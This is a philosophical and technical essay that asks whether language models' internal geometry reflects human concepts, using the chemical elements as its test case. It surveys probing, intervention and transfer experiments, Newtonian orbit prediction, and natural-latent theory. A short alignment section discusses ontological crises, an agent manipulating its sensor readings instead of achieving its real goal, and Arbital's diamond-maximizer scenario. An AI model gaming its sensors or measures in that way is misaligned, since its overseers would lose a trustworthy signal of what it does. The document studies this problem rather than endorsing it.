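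Another approach is to look at where a model's words came from. On the causal theory of Kripke and Putnam, a word refers to whatever people originally used it to name, and later speakers inherit that reference. Somebody who knows no chemistry can therefore still ask what chlorine is. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) extends this idea to language models. The models' training text has the right kind of history, so the word "chlorine" in a model's answer may refer to chlorine even if the model has no access to that history.

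Causal history is a good reason to think that the model's words refer, but it makes the geometry irrelevant. On the causal theory, a model that put chlorine among the fruits would still refer to chlorine but would be wrong about it. The theory also applies less well to the vectors inside the model, since earlier speakers didn't pass those on. If a researcher uses causal history to establish that a model and a chemist mean the same thing, the match between their structures is not part of the evidence.

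### One table and two concepts of an element

Chemists have kept a classification while changing the concept behind it. Antoine Lavoisier and his collaborators published a list of elements in 1789 and thought of most of them as substances that chemists could isolate but not break down further. Mendeleev wanted a more abstract concept of an element. He pointed out that mercury oxide contains mercury and oxygen, but neither a liquid metal nor a gas.

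The radiochemist Friedrich Paneth later named the two senses. A *simple substance* is the uncombined element, such as the green gas chlorine. A *basic substance* is what survives when elements combine, as chlorine does in table salt. Scerri explains in *Some Aspects of the Metaphysics of Chemistry* that atomic weight was the only defining property of Mendeleev's basic substances. Paneth replaced it with atomic number.

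The discovery of isotopes made this choice urgent. As Scerri recounts, the periodic table had about 90 elements, and chemists suddenly seemed to have 300. Some thought the periodic system would have to be abandoned. Paneth argued that the new "elements" were new only as simple substances, and that the table classified basic substances. He and George de Hevesy made electrical cells from different isotopes of bismuth and found that the cells' voltages were indistinguishable. With a few exceptions, isotopes of the same element behave alike in chemical reactions, so chemists kept giving each element one place in the table.

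The two criteria classify some atoms differently. An atom of argon-40 weighs almost the same as an atom of calcium-40, but they are different elements because argon has 18 protons and calcium has 20. Argon-38 is lighter than argon-40 but is the same element. If chemists had classified single atoms by weight, they would have grouped argon-40 with calcium-40 and separated it from argon-38.

The periodic table hardly changed when Paneth redefined "element". Chlorine was above bromine both before and after, so a model that reproduced the table perfectly would be consistent with either concept. A follower of Kripke would reply that "gold" referred to the same element all along. But even if Mendeleev and Paneth used "gold" for the same element and classified the known elements the same way, they would have drawn different conclusions about a newly discovered isotope.

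IUPAC's definition of "element" still covers both senses: a species of atoms with the same number of protons, and a pure substance made of such atoms. A language model's vector for "chlorine" probably mixes the two, since writers use the word for a poisonous gas and for an ingredient of salt. The vectors that Li and Walsh averaged over many materials come closer to describing a basic substance, because they reflect what chlorine atoms have in common across compounds.

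But the interatomic potentials they compared can't show whether a model defines elements by weight or by atomic number, because their input includes atomic numbers but not masses. A researcher could test a language model instead by describing three atoms without naming them: one with 18 protons and 22 neutrons, one with 18 protons and 20 neutrons, and one with 20 protons and 20 neutrons. If the model has the modern concept, it should treat the first two as the same element, even though the first and third have the same total number of protons and neutrons.

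Scerri also notices that Paneth, Kripke and Putnam all identify an element by its atomic number and set aside its observable properties. If they are right, the similarity between chlorine and bromine is not part of what makes something chlorine. A model's map of chemical similarities would then be evidence about how well the model understands the behaviour of the elements, but much weaker evidence about whether it shares our concept of any one element.

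### Shared geometry without Plato

The recent evidence that different models develop similar geometries has revived these questions. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp separate five claims that they think defenders of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis have run together:

- Different kinds of representation, such as texts and images, share a common structure.
- The amount of shared structure is growing.
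- The shared structure represents the world accurately.
- Its accuracy is increasing.
- It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

They accept the first claim, reject the last, and take no position on the other three. One of their arguments is about dragons. The vector for the English word "dragon" is near those for "serpent" and "monster", and the vector for the Portuguese word is near those for "serpente" and "monstro". Pictures of dragons also resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. The geometry matches across languages and between words and pictures, although there are no dragons for it to represent. Phlogiston, the non-existent substance that eighteenth-century chemists used to explain burning, would be an example from chemistry.

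Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared geometry to the fact that things occur together in people's experience, and people then mention and photograph them together. Mountains and trails, for example, appear together in accounts of hiking trips. On their account, a representation is about a thing because that thing played the right part in producing it, and a word like "dragon" can belong to the system without being about anything. They offer this as a sketch and do not specify what the right part is.

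Ramidi and Scharp also think that the shared geometry helps to answer a well-known argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They say that it can't understand the word "coconut" because it has never had any contact with coconuts. Ramidi and Scharp reply that an octopus with a camera could build a map of images, match it to its map of words, and work out what a coconut looks like without having seen one.

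This account of how the octopus could find out what the word means is convincing, but it relies on the camera, which gives the octopus the contact with the world that Bender and Koller said it lacked. In this account, the causal link supplies the meaning and the shared geometry spreads it from one system to another. Ramidi and Scharp's theory supports this, since it makes representations depend on how the world produced them.

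Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning also reject the inference from convergence to Platonism. *Reality and Practice* points out that the mathematics of the hypothesis only compares how representations relate to one another, and that the models converge on co-occurrence statistics, none of which requires ideal objects. The paper prefers an account based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which people's practices connect words with images, and categories are useful groupings whose members need not all share one feature. On this account, the models' common geometry reflects those practices at one point in time, and the practices keep changing.

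The history of the elements fits this account only in part. Chemists changed how they used the word "element", but a snapshot of only the known elements would have looked much the same before and after. The change would have shown up only in a snapshot that also included isotopes.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that people who discuss convergence sometimes start with the engineers' sense of "representation" and end with the philosophers'. Engineers use the word for any internal encoding that helps a model learn and generalise. Philosophers of mind usually want more, such as an account of what makes the encoding about one thing rather than another. An engineer can therefore call a vector a representation of chlorine without settling whether it is about chlorine. The paper also argues that evidence of alignment alone can't support strong conclusions about reality.

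### Concepts or stand-ins

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, starts from a modest view of concepts, on which many animals can have them. An animal with a concept can apply it to new cases and combine it with other concepts. For example, a dog might treat a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but treat a third dog only as a threat. The best explanation may be that it has separate concepts of the dogs and of the ways they can behave.

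Boge also uses a proposal by Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, who drew on studies of a parrot called Alex. They say that to have the concept of red, an animal needs at least one contrasting colour and a pair of contrasting properties of another sort, such as round and square, which it can combine with the colours. They call this a minimal semantic net. The six elements in the plane have the right form for one, since they are arranged in two columns and three rows. But the animal must also use these distinctions successfully in its behaviour, which a pattern of points can't show.

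Even by this modest standard, Boge doubts that neural networks have concepts, because they make unusual mistakes and we lack evidence that they are conscious. Boge suggests that they instead have *functional concept proxies*, which are parts of a network that give it the abilities a concept would give a person, but that sometimes fail in ways a concept would not.

Consciousness seems the weaker of these reasons, because it is unclear why classifying halogens and predicting how they react would require it. The mistakes matter more, but they vary from one network to another, and networks have improved greatly since Boge wrote. If a model has a proxy for "halogen", it should get some questions about halogens wrong in revealing ways. It might predict that chlorine forms a salt with sodium but fail to predict the same of an invented element one electron short of a full outer shell. If researchers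 looked hard for such failures and found none, it would be hard to say what the proxy lacked.

Boge also worries that a network may classify things correctly by features for which people have no concept, so that it predicts well but nobody understands why. A recovered taxonomy can't reveal such features, because a researcher who looks for the columns of the periodic table will find only categories that people already have.

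### If concepts are their relations

There is still a serious case that a good enough match in structure is a match of concepts. It starts from structuralism in linguistics, which holds that a word gets its meaning from its relations to the other words in the language. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) argues that word vectors work in the same way. Retraining a model from a different random start gives every word new numbers, so the numbers themselves can't carry the meaning. If human concepts also consist entirely of their relations to one another, two systems with the same relations have the same concepts.

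Defenders of this view can accept that six points allow several labellings, because people have thousands of concepts. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Brett Roads and Bradley Love, who matched concepts from text with concepts from images by their similarities alone. The matching became easier as the number of concepts grew. In another study Ramidi and Scharp describe, an artificial learner saw two new words and two new pictures and had to pair them by comparing each with concepts it already knew. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the learner was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83. A third group matched a vision model to a language model without any paired examples, and could then sort pictures into ten classes with 51% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance.

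These results show that the relations between concepts carry a great deal of information about which concept is which. They don't yet show that a concept consists only of its relations. The relations could be a reliable clue to something else, just as a fingerprint can identify a person without being what makes them that person.

The defender's better argument is that we seem to have nothing beyond relations in our own case either. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) defends Russell against Newman by arguing that knowledge of structure can be informative and, drawing on Quine, suggests it may be the most we can hope for. If so, we can't demand more of a model. For example, two chemists who agree that they share the concept of chlorine have only compared what they say about it, what they do with it and which bottles they point to.

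If the relations that have to match include causal links to bottled samples, instruments and reactions, the structural view is compatible with the claim that such links help to fix meaning. The networks that sorted colours by list number would fail this test, because reshuffling the list changes their responses but not the others'. Fodor and Lepore could still say that the causal links alone fix the meaning. That is plausible for chlorine, which people could have named by pointing at a sample.

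Nobody could define the halogens by pointing at one of them, because a sample of chlorine is also a sample of a gas, a nonmetal and a poison. To have the concept, a person has to know something about how chlorine, bromine and iodine resemble one another and differ from sodium. A match between the model's relations and ours is therefore better evidence that it shares our concept of a halogen than that it shares our concept of chlorine. The match would have to cover much more than how close the elements' names are to one another in the model, including how the elements behave in compounds and what can be inferred about a new member of the family.

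## Whether the model uses the categories it appears to contain

A network can carry information that never affects its answers. Suppose a model with the six invented vectors must output the number of electron shells in each element. Lithium and fluorine have two, sodium and chlorine have three, and potassium and bromine have four, so the model only needs to add 1 to the first number in each vector. A probe on the second number still separates the alkali metals from the halogens perfectly, but a researcher could replace that number with anything and every answer would stay the same.

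In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested a program that had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. The program received the exact positions and speeds, so a probe could read them perfectly, but the researchers added noise to the part that predicted the next moment. As the noise grew, the program did worse while the probe's score stayed perfect.

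A probe can also succeed when the network relies on a different category from the one the researcher has in mind. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a network that learned to recognise photographs of hangars and seemed to pick up the concept of an aeroplane. Räz points out that it may have been detecting shiny tubes with horizontal bars. Aeroplanes and these shapes usually appear together in photographs of hangars.

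### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The vectors carry information that goes with the category | The information is missing, or the probe is too simple to extract it |
| Probe with control labels | The success depends on this category, because the probe does much worse with invented ones | The probe can learn almost any labels, so its accuracy says little |
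| Intervention | Changing the representation changes the answer as the category predicts, at least for that prompt | The model doesn't use the category there, or the researcher changed the wrong thing |
| Transfer | The model draws on the category in tasks it did not train on | The model lacks the category, or learning the new task did not draw on it |

Control labels matter because a probe can often fit arbitrary labels. Suppose a researcher describes each of 50 elements by 30 numbers, as Lei and Cooper did, and then assigns each element to one of two classes by tossing a coin. Unless the vectors are specially arranged, a linear probe can fit about 96% of such random classifications perfectly. Testing the probe on new elements exposes this problem, which new sentences about the same elements would miss. If the probe scores 95% on the real groups and 93% on the coin-toss groups, the researcher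 has mainly shown that the model can tell elements apart.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether a probe could rank true statements above near misses such as "S₃ is an abelian group" (S₃ is a group, but not an abelian one). A probe trained only on statements about other structures did so in 98% of comparisons for the larger of two models, while the same kind of probe given only word counts did so in 20%. The model's vectors therefore carry information about membership that word counts alone don't provide, but this result doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes.

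Gangloff also tried interventions, with less success. The usual method takes the average vector for texts about a concept, subtracts the average for all concepts, and adds the result to the model's activations as it generates text. A second model, used to judge the output, detected no increase in how much the text was about the concept, although it did detect a single relevant sentence when Gangloff inserted one. The vectors for mathematical concepts were nearly at right angles to the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. The interventions may therefore have failed because this method finds the wrong direction, rather than because the model does not use the concept.

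Lei and Cooper's patches passed an intervention test, since they changed Llama's answers, but only for atomic numbers. Unlike a transfer test, an intervention identifies which part of the model affects the answers. However, a transfer test covers more of what people mean by using a category.

### The same taxonomy in two models

Two models can have nearly identical taxonomies and differ in how well they apply them. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of models in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. In each pair, one model was trained only on text, and the other was the same model after further training on images and text. Each model read a description of a scene, without seeing an image, and answered a yes-or-no question that replaced an object's name with a broader category. For example, if the description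 mentioned a dog on a surfboard, the question might be whether there were any mammals. A model got credit only if it also answered correctly for four wrong categories, such as fruit.

The model with image training did better in six of the seven pairs. Better reading of the scenes can't fully explain this, because most of the image-trained models still led when the researchers counted only scenes where a model had answered the original question about the dog correctly. Yet the two models in each pair arranged their word vectors in almost the same way, with RSA scores of 0.95 or more. They also matched WordNet about equally well, with scores of 0.38 to 0.43, and in most pairs both models did similarly on direct questions such as whether a cat is an animal.

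Qin and colleagues examined words in context for one pair of models and found a difference between the two. A model was more likely to answer correctly if its vector for "dog" in the description was closer to its vector for "mammal" in the question than to those for the wrong categories. This link was often stronger in the model with image training. They conclude that image training helps a model use its taxonomic knowledge but leaves the knowledge itself largely unchanged. The results fit this conclusion, but the researchers did not intervene on any vectors and acknowledge that they have no causal evidence.

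They also suggest that images might help with categories whose members look alike, such as horses and other equines. The image-trained model did better on these categories. The estimated effect of this resemblance was 0.52 in that model and 0.23 in its text-only partner, with standard errors of 0.19 and 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### From bird to fish

A researcher intervening on a taxonomy needs to know what should change and what should stay the same, and Park and colleagues' account of hierarchy provides this. As Nava and Wyart describe the account, a concept's vector is meaningful because of what people can do with it. Moving along the vector should make the model more likely to express the concept without affecting unrelated concepts. A move from bird to fish should therefore change the kind of animal, but not the probability that the thing is an animal.

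Suppose "animal" has the vector (2, 0), "bird" has (2, 1) and "fish" has (2, −1). The step from bird to fish, (0, −2), is at right angles to the animal vector, so bird and fish have the same inner product with the animal vector, 4. This inner product measures how strongly a vector expresses "animal".

In a real model, whether two vectors are at right angles depends on how researchers measure angles. Park and colleagues use a *causal inner product*, which *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) also applies. For two vectors x and y, it amounts to

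⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

Here Σ measures how the unembedding vectors vary across the whole vocabulary. Dividing by it gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot.

Gemma's unembedding vectors do contain the right angles, but word counts alone produce nearly the same ones, so their presence doesn't show that the model uses them. Gangloff applied Park and colleagues' method to mathematical structures, though, and did not find right angles. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that many pairs of features have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, where a right angle would give 0. With a cosine of 0.2, moving a word ten units along one feature also moves it two units along the other. People's ratings of words overlap in a similar way, so this isn't necessarily a defect.

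*Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested the inner product on a different task, aligning representations across languages. In 17 models, directions derived from it helped no more than randomised directions with the same spread. This is evidence against treating the inner product as a special way to measure angles, but the experiment didn't test hierarchy.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) came closest to switching a model's representation of an animal from bird to fish while the model runs. They used their own method to find directions for categories in hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. To move Paris to Germany, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the vector for Paris and added the one for "part of Germany". On Llama 3.1 8B, such edits made the new answer more likely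 than the old one 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size.

The results also include information that researchers can read but cannot reliably use to steer the model. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, they identified an organism's parent category correctly from the vectors 80% of the time, but their edits worked only 12% of the time.

Sakata and colleagues then checked the higher levels of the hierarchy. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should leave it in Asia, while moving it to France should put it in Europe. When the continent was supposed to stay the same, the edits changed the country 42% of the time and preserved the continent 85% of the time. An edit that does nothing also preserves the continent, so the 85% overstates how well the edits worked. A better measure is how often both happened for the same place. From the two rates alone, this could be anywhere from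 27% to 42%.

When the continent was supposed to change, the model preferred the new continent to the old one 63% of the time, but the new country to the old one only 30% of the time. If both figures cover the same places, then in at least 33% of cases the model preferred the new continent but the old country, which is like putting Tokyo in both Japan and Europe. The directions clearly affect the answers, but Park and colleagues' account would require the model to keep country and continent consistent, and it doesn't do so reliably.

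### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained those orbits and also applied to problems Kepler's ellipses could not help with. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics.

A network with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position in a sequence by training on ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, and its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

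In Newton's mechanics, a planet's motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the *state*. A network that relied on the state should quickly learn other tasks that depend on it. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small tasks, each based on a different simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar states.

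The researchers also trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. In five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. We shouldn't take these formulas too literally, because the search returns something however poor the predictions are. But when a simple method received the true state and the same training examples, the search found Newton's law all five times, so the task was possible.

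Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of mid-2025. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although textbooks that state Newton's law are common in such models' training data. Newer models may do better.

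Evidence from the board game Othello is more mixed. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predict a legal next move, and earlier researchers had used probes to read the board state from such networks. Vafa and colleagues randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board, trained the networks on 100 examples, and checked whether they gave the same answer for different orders of moves that lead to the same board. They tested a transformer, the usual design for language models. It scored 0.70 on treating identical boards alike and 0.62 on telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer that had no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

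The trained networks were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same legal moves. They were trained to predict moves, which didn't require telling those boards apart. A language model could similarly merge two elements that chemists distinguish if the same words tend to follow their names.

However, Vafa and colleagues go too far when they say that these networks don't use the board as a guide in new tasks. In another of their experiments, the networks had to learn whether black or white had more tiles. The transformer trained on Othello got 96% right and the one without that training got 75%, so something useful about the board must have carried over.

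### Can a different network learn Newton's law?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the network failed on orbits because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and each token started with an unrelated random vector. The vectors for neighbouring positions were therefore no more alike at first than those for distant ones, and training only partly brought them together. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many earlier positions the networks received.

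They then used linear probes to look for forces and for the shape of the orbit. These are the approximate R² values:

| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

With a long history the network was more like Kepler, and with a short one it was more like Newton. The reason is simple. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

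next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, while one given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The network given 100 positions predicted long orbits more accurately.

This is good evidence that the format of the data and the length of the history affect what a network represents. It doesn't refute Vafa and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not test whether their networks could apply the force to new tasks. Liu and colleagues also gave every sun the same gravitational pull. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass, and two positions are not enough to determine it, so a network that sees only two positions would fail on their data.

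Good performance on the original task doesn't show that a model uses the categories it appears to contain either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied systems that learn to control simulated objects by predicting what will happen next. One system, TD-MPC2, often performed well even when its predictions were inaccurate. When it worked from images, its scores fell sharply on two of three tasks after the researchers removed the parts that had learned directly from rewards and made it plan with its predictions alone. Across 30 tasks that a larger version learned without images, they found no correlation between its performance and the accuracy of its predictions.

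### What Mendeleev did with his table

Mendeleev set a high standard for using a taxonomy. In 1871 he described three missing elements that belonged in the same columns as boron, aluminium and silicon. Chemists later found all three: gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. His description of germanium, which he called eka-silicon, was especially detailed:

| Property | Mendeleev's prediction | First measurements |
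|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.3 |
| Density of the metal (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Density of the oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Boiling point of the chloride | Below 100 °C | 86 °C |
| Density of the chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Mendeleev even trusted his periodic table over a measurement of gallium's density. He had predicted 5.9, but the metal's discoverer, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, first reported 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq de Boisbaudran purified the metal, measured it again and got 5.9.

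Mendeleev could not have copied these numbers, because nobody had them. He worked them out from neighbouring elements, as he did with selenium, and inferred several properties from a single position in the periodic table. Late in life he also predicted two elements lighter than hydrogen, neither of which exists. So we shouldn't expect a model to be right every time, but we can ask whether it infers new facts from an element's position.

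### A test with missing facts

Asking a language model about germanium doesn't test this, because it has probably read the answers. Researchers would have to keep some facts from it:

1. Choose about twenty elements and several properties of each to withhold, with different properties for different elements, so that the model can still learn what a boiling point is.
2. Delete those facts from the training text, along with anything that gives them away, and train a model on the rest. The formula GeCl₄, for example, reveals how many chlorine atoms germanium binds.
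3. Record where each element lies in the model's geometry before asking about the missing facts.
4. Ask for those facts, and compare the answers with predictions from simple word vectors trained on the same text.
5. Move an element's vector to another element's position and ask again. If the model gets the facts from the position, the answers about different properties should all change together.

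Rival layouts of the periodic table make different predictions because they give an element different neighbours. In the 18-column chart, germanium is between silicon and tin, whose chlorides boil at 58 °C and 114 °C. Their average, 86 °C, matches the measured boiling point of germanium's chloride. In the eight-column table, the elements directly above and below germanium are titanium and zirconium. Titanium's chloride boils at 136 °C, and zirconium's turns straight from solid to gas at about 331 °C, so the average is about 234 °C. Mendeleev used an eight-column table, but he knew that alternate rows belonged together and based his prediction on silicon and tin.

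Researchers should compare the model's answers with both the true values and each layout's predictions. An answer near 234 °C would be wrong for germanium, but it would be good evidence that the model relied on the eight-column layout. They would need to test many properties, because a single one can favour either layout for reasons that have little to do with the model.

Some facts can also show whether the deletion worked. Aluminium melts at 660 °C and indium at 157 °C, so someone who knew only gallium's neighbours might guess about 400 °C, but gallium melts at 30 °C. If the model answers "30", the fact probably remained somewhere in its training data.

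Training a large model from scratch is expensive. A cheaper test would adapt Vafa and colleagues' method, using an invented property that cannot be in any model's training data. Researchers would toss a coin for each column to decide whether its elements are "type A" or "type B", tell the model the types of a few elements, and ask about the others. They would repeat this many times with new tosses. A model that uses the columns should extend chlorine's type to bromine. If it also extends chlorine's type to manganese, it is using something like the eight-column table. When neon and beryllium have different types, the model's answer for helium would show whether it is following the usual chart, which puts helium with neon, or the left-step table, which puts helium with beryllium.

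This version is easier to pass, because word vectors that merely place "chlorine" near "bromine" would also be enough to extend the type from one to the other. The model would therefore have to do better than word vectors. Because the types are invented, even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model can work out how an unfamiliar element behaves.

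## Ontology identification and natural latents

A model that passed those tests would have a category much like ours and would use it. It could still lose the category later, because further learning can replace its whole model of the world. Chemists went through such a change when atomic number replaced atomic weight, and they could argue about what "element" should now mean. An artificial agent with a goal about elements would need some rule for deciding this.

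### When a goal outlives its model

Such an agent faces what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an *ontological crisis*. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model of the world, which may not mention atoms. If it doesn't, the goal no longer refers to anything in the model the agent plans with.

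Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which every model has to predict. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a reading is only a stand-in that the agent might learn to manipulate.

De Blanc's own approach is to translate the states of the new model into those of the old one. If φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t, the agent values the new state at

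U(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

where the sum runs over all the old states. To find φ, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each model stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly what the new model predicts by itself.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third locations. The agent therefore still heads for the right end.

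That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If the goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the same translation would give the new second location a value of 1 and the middle location about 0.5. Neither model shows whether the programmers would have wanted the middle location to count for half. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

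### Making diamond in the wrong universe

Besides the difficulty of finding diamonds in the agent's model, Arbital describes a second one. The programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and so may not know what diamonds really are. A recovered taxonomy could not help them find out.

Suppose the agent can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, and it then sees experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, but this agent can't, because no universe it can consider contains nuclei. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a huge computer, built from indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

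Real agents would probably meet a milder version of this long before they discovered new physics. According to Arbital, an agent will likely find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it learns anything new about what they are made of.

Even a successful translation involves decisions about borderline cases. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has, including carbon-14. Someone who didn't know about neutrons could not have written that rule. Arbital compares this choice to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know everything relevant about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee.

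A reader objects in a comment on Arbital's article that nobody would define diamond by hand in this way. The reader argues that an agent that learned what a "programmer" is from experience could repeat the same learning process after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection, and today's language models do learn words from examples rather than from a list of atoms. But relearning a word works only if the new model contains something the word can refer to.

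### Would any capable learner have our categories?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect that the new model will contain something suitable. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information needed for prediction, and the hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds will converge on some of the same abstractions. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner distinguish this hypothesis from the "redundant information hypothesis", a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. The description could be wrong even if minds do converge.

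Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a box, which he discusses in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about how fast they are moving. An observer's knowledge of the individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction, and only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help. Wentworth argues that this would be true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas and not on the observer.

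### Two conditions and a theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state this idea mathematically. A *latent* is a variable that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as measurements of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and let Λ be a latent. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

The first is *mediation*. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂:

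P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is *redundancy*. Either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of the gas nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it accurately from either chunk, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, each of which meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is also redundant, Bob's latent determines Alice's, however strange Bob's latent is.

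The exact case has a short proof. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well. They are also always equal, by redundancy. Two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies, just as two separately tossed coins are certain to match only if each always lands the same way. So Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

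The theorem also holds in reverse. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. So for Alice's guarantee to cover every possible Bob, her latent must be computable from X₁ alone. By the same argument, it must also be computable from X₂ alone, which gives the redundancy condition.

Real cases meet the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent misses ε₁ bits of the information that the two observations share, and either observation leaves up to ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then

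uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

In their example, somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. Tosses are independent once we know the bias, so ε₁ is zero and, by the theorem, the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

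### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is quite general because the agents have to agree only on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. But it guarantees only that a translation exists. If Bob's latent is a complete recording of X₁, the translation has to include everything needed to recognise Alice's category in raw data. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words go with which latents.

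The theorem also does not cover geometry. Any code that gives each value of a latent its own symbol carries the same information, so a model could store the columns of the periodic table as angles, as whole numbers or in no visible order. Wentworth lists which representations are natural as an open problem. The theorem therefore does not support a spiral in a model's vectors, although it may support the sorting of elements into families.

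### Is "alkali metal" a natural latent?

Chemistry gives an example small enough to calculate. Suppose someone picks one of eight metals at random: the first four alkali metals (group 1) and the first four metals of group 2. We can observe its ionisation energy (the energy needed to remove one electron from each atom), the number of metal atoms per oxygen atom in its ordinary oxide, and what happens when we drop it into cold water.

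| Metal | Ionisation energy (kJ/mol) | Metal atoms per oxygen | In cold water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 520 | 2 | Fizzes |
| Sodium | 496 | 2 | Fizzes |
| Potassium | 419 | 2 | Catches fire |
| Rubidium | 403 | 2 | Catches fire |
| Beryllium | 900 | 1 | Little or nothing |
| Magnesium | 738 | 1 | Little or nothing |
| Calcium | 590 | 1 | Fizzes |
| Strontium | 549 | 1 | Fizzes |

Whether the metal is an alkali metal is fairly redundant. Either the oxide or the ionisation energy is enough to determine it. The ionisation energy is below 535 for the alkali metals and above 535 for the others. The reaction with water is also enough, unless the metal fizzes. Four of the eight metals fizz, and two of those that fizz are alkali metals, so the reaction leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits.

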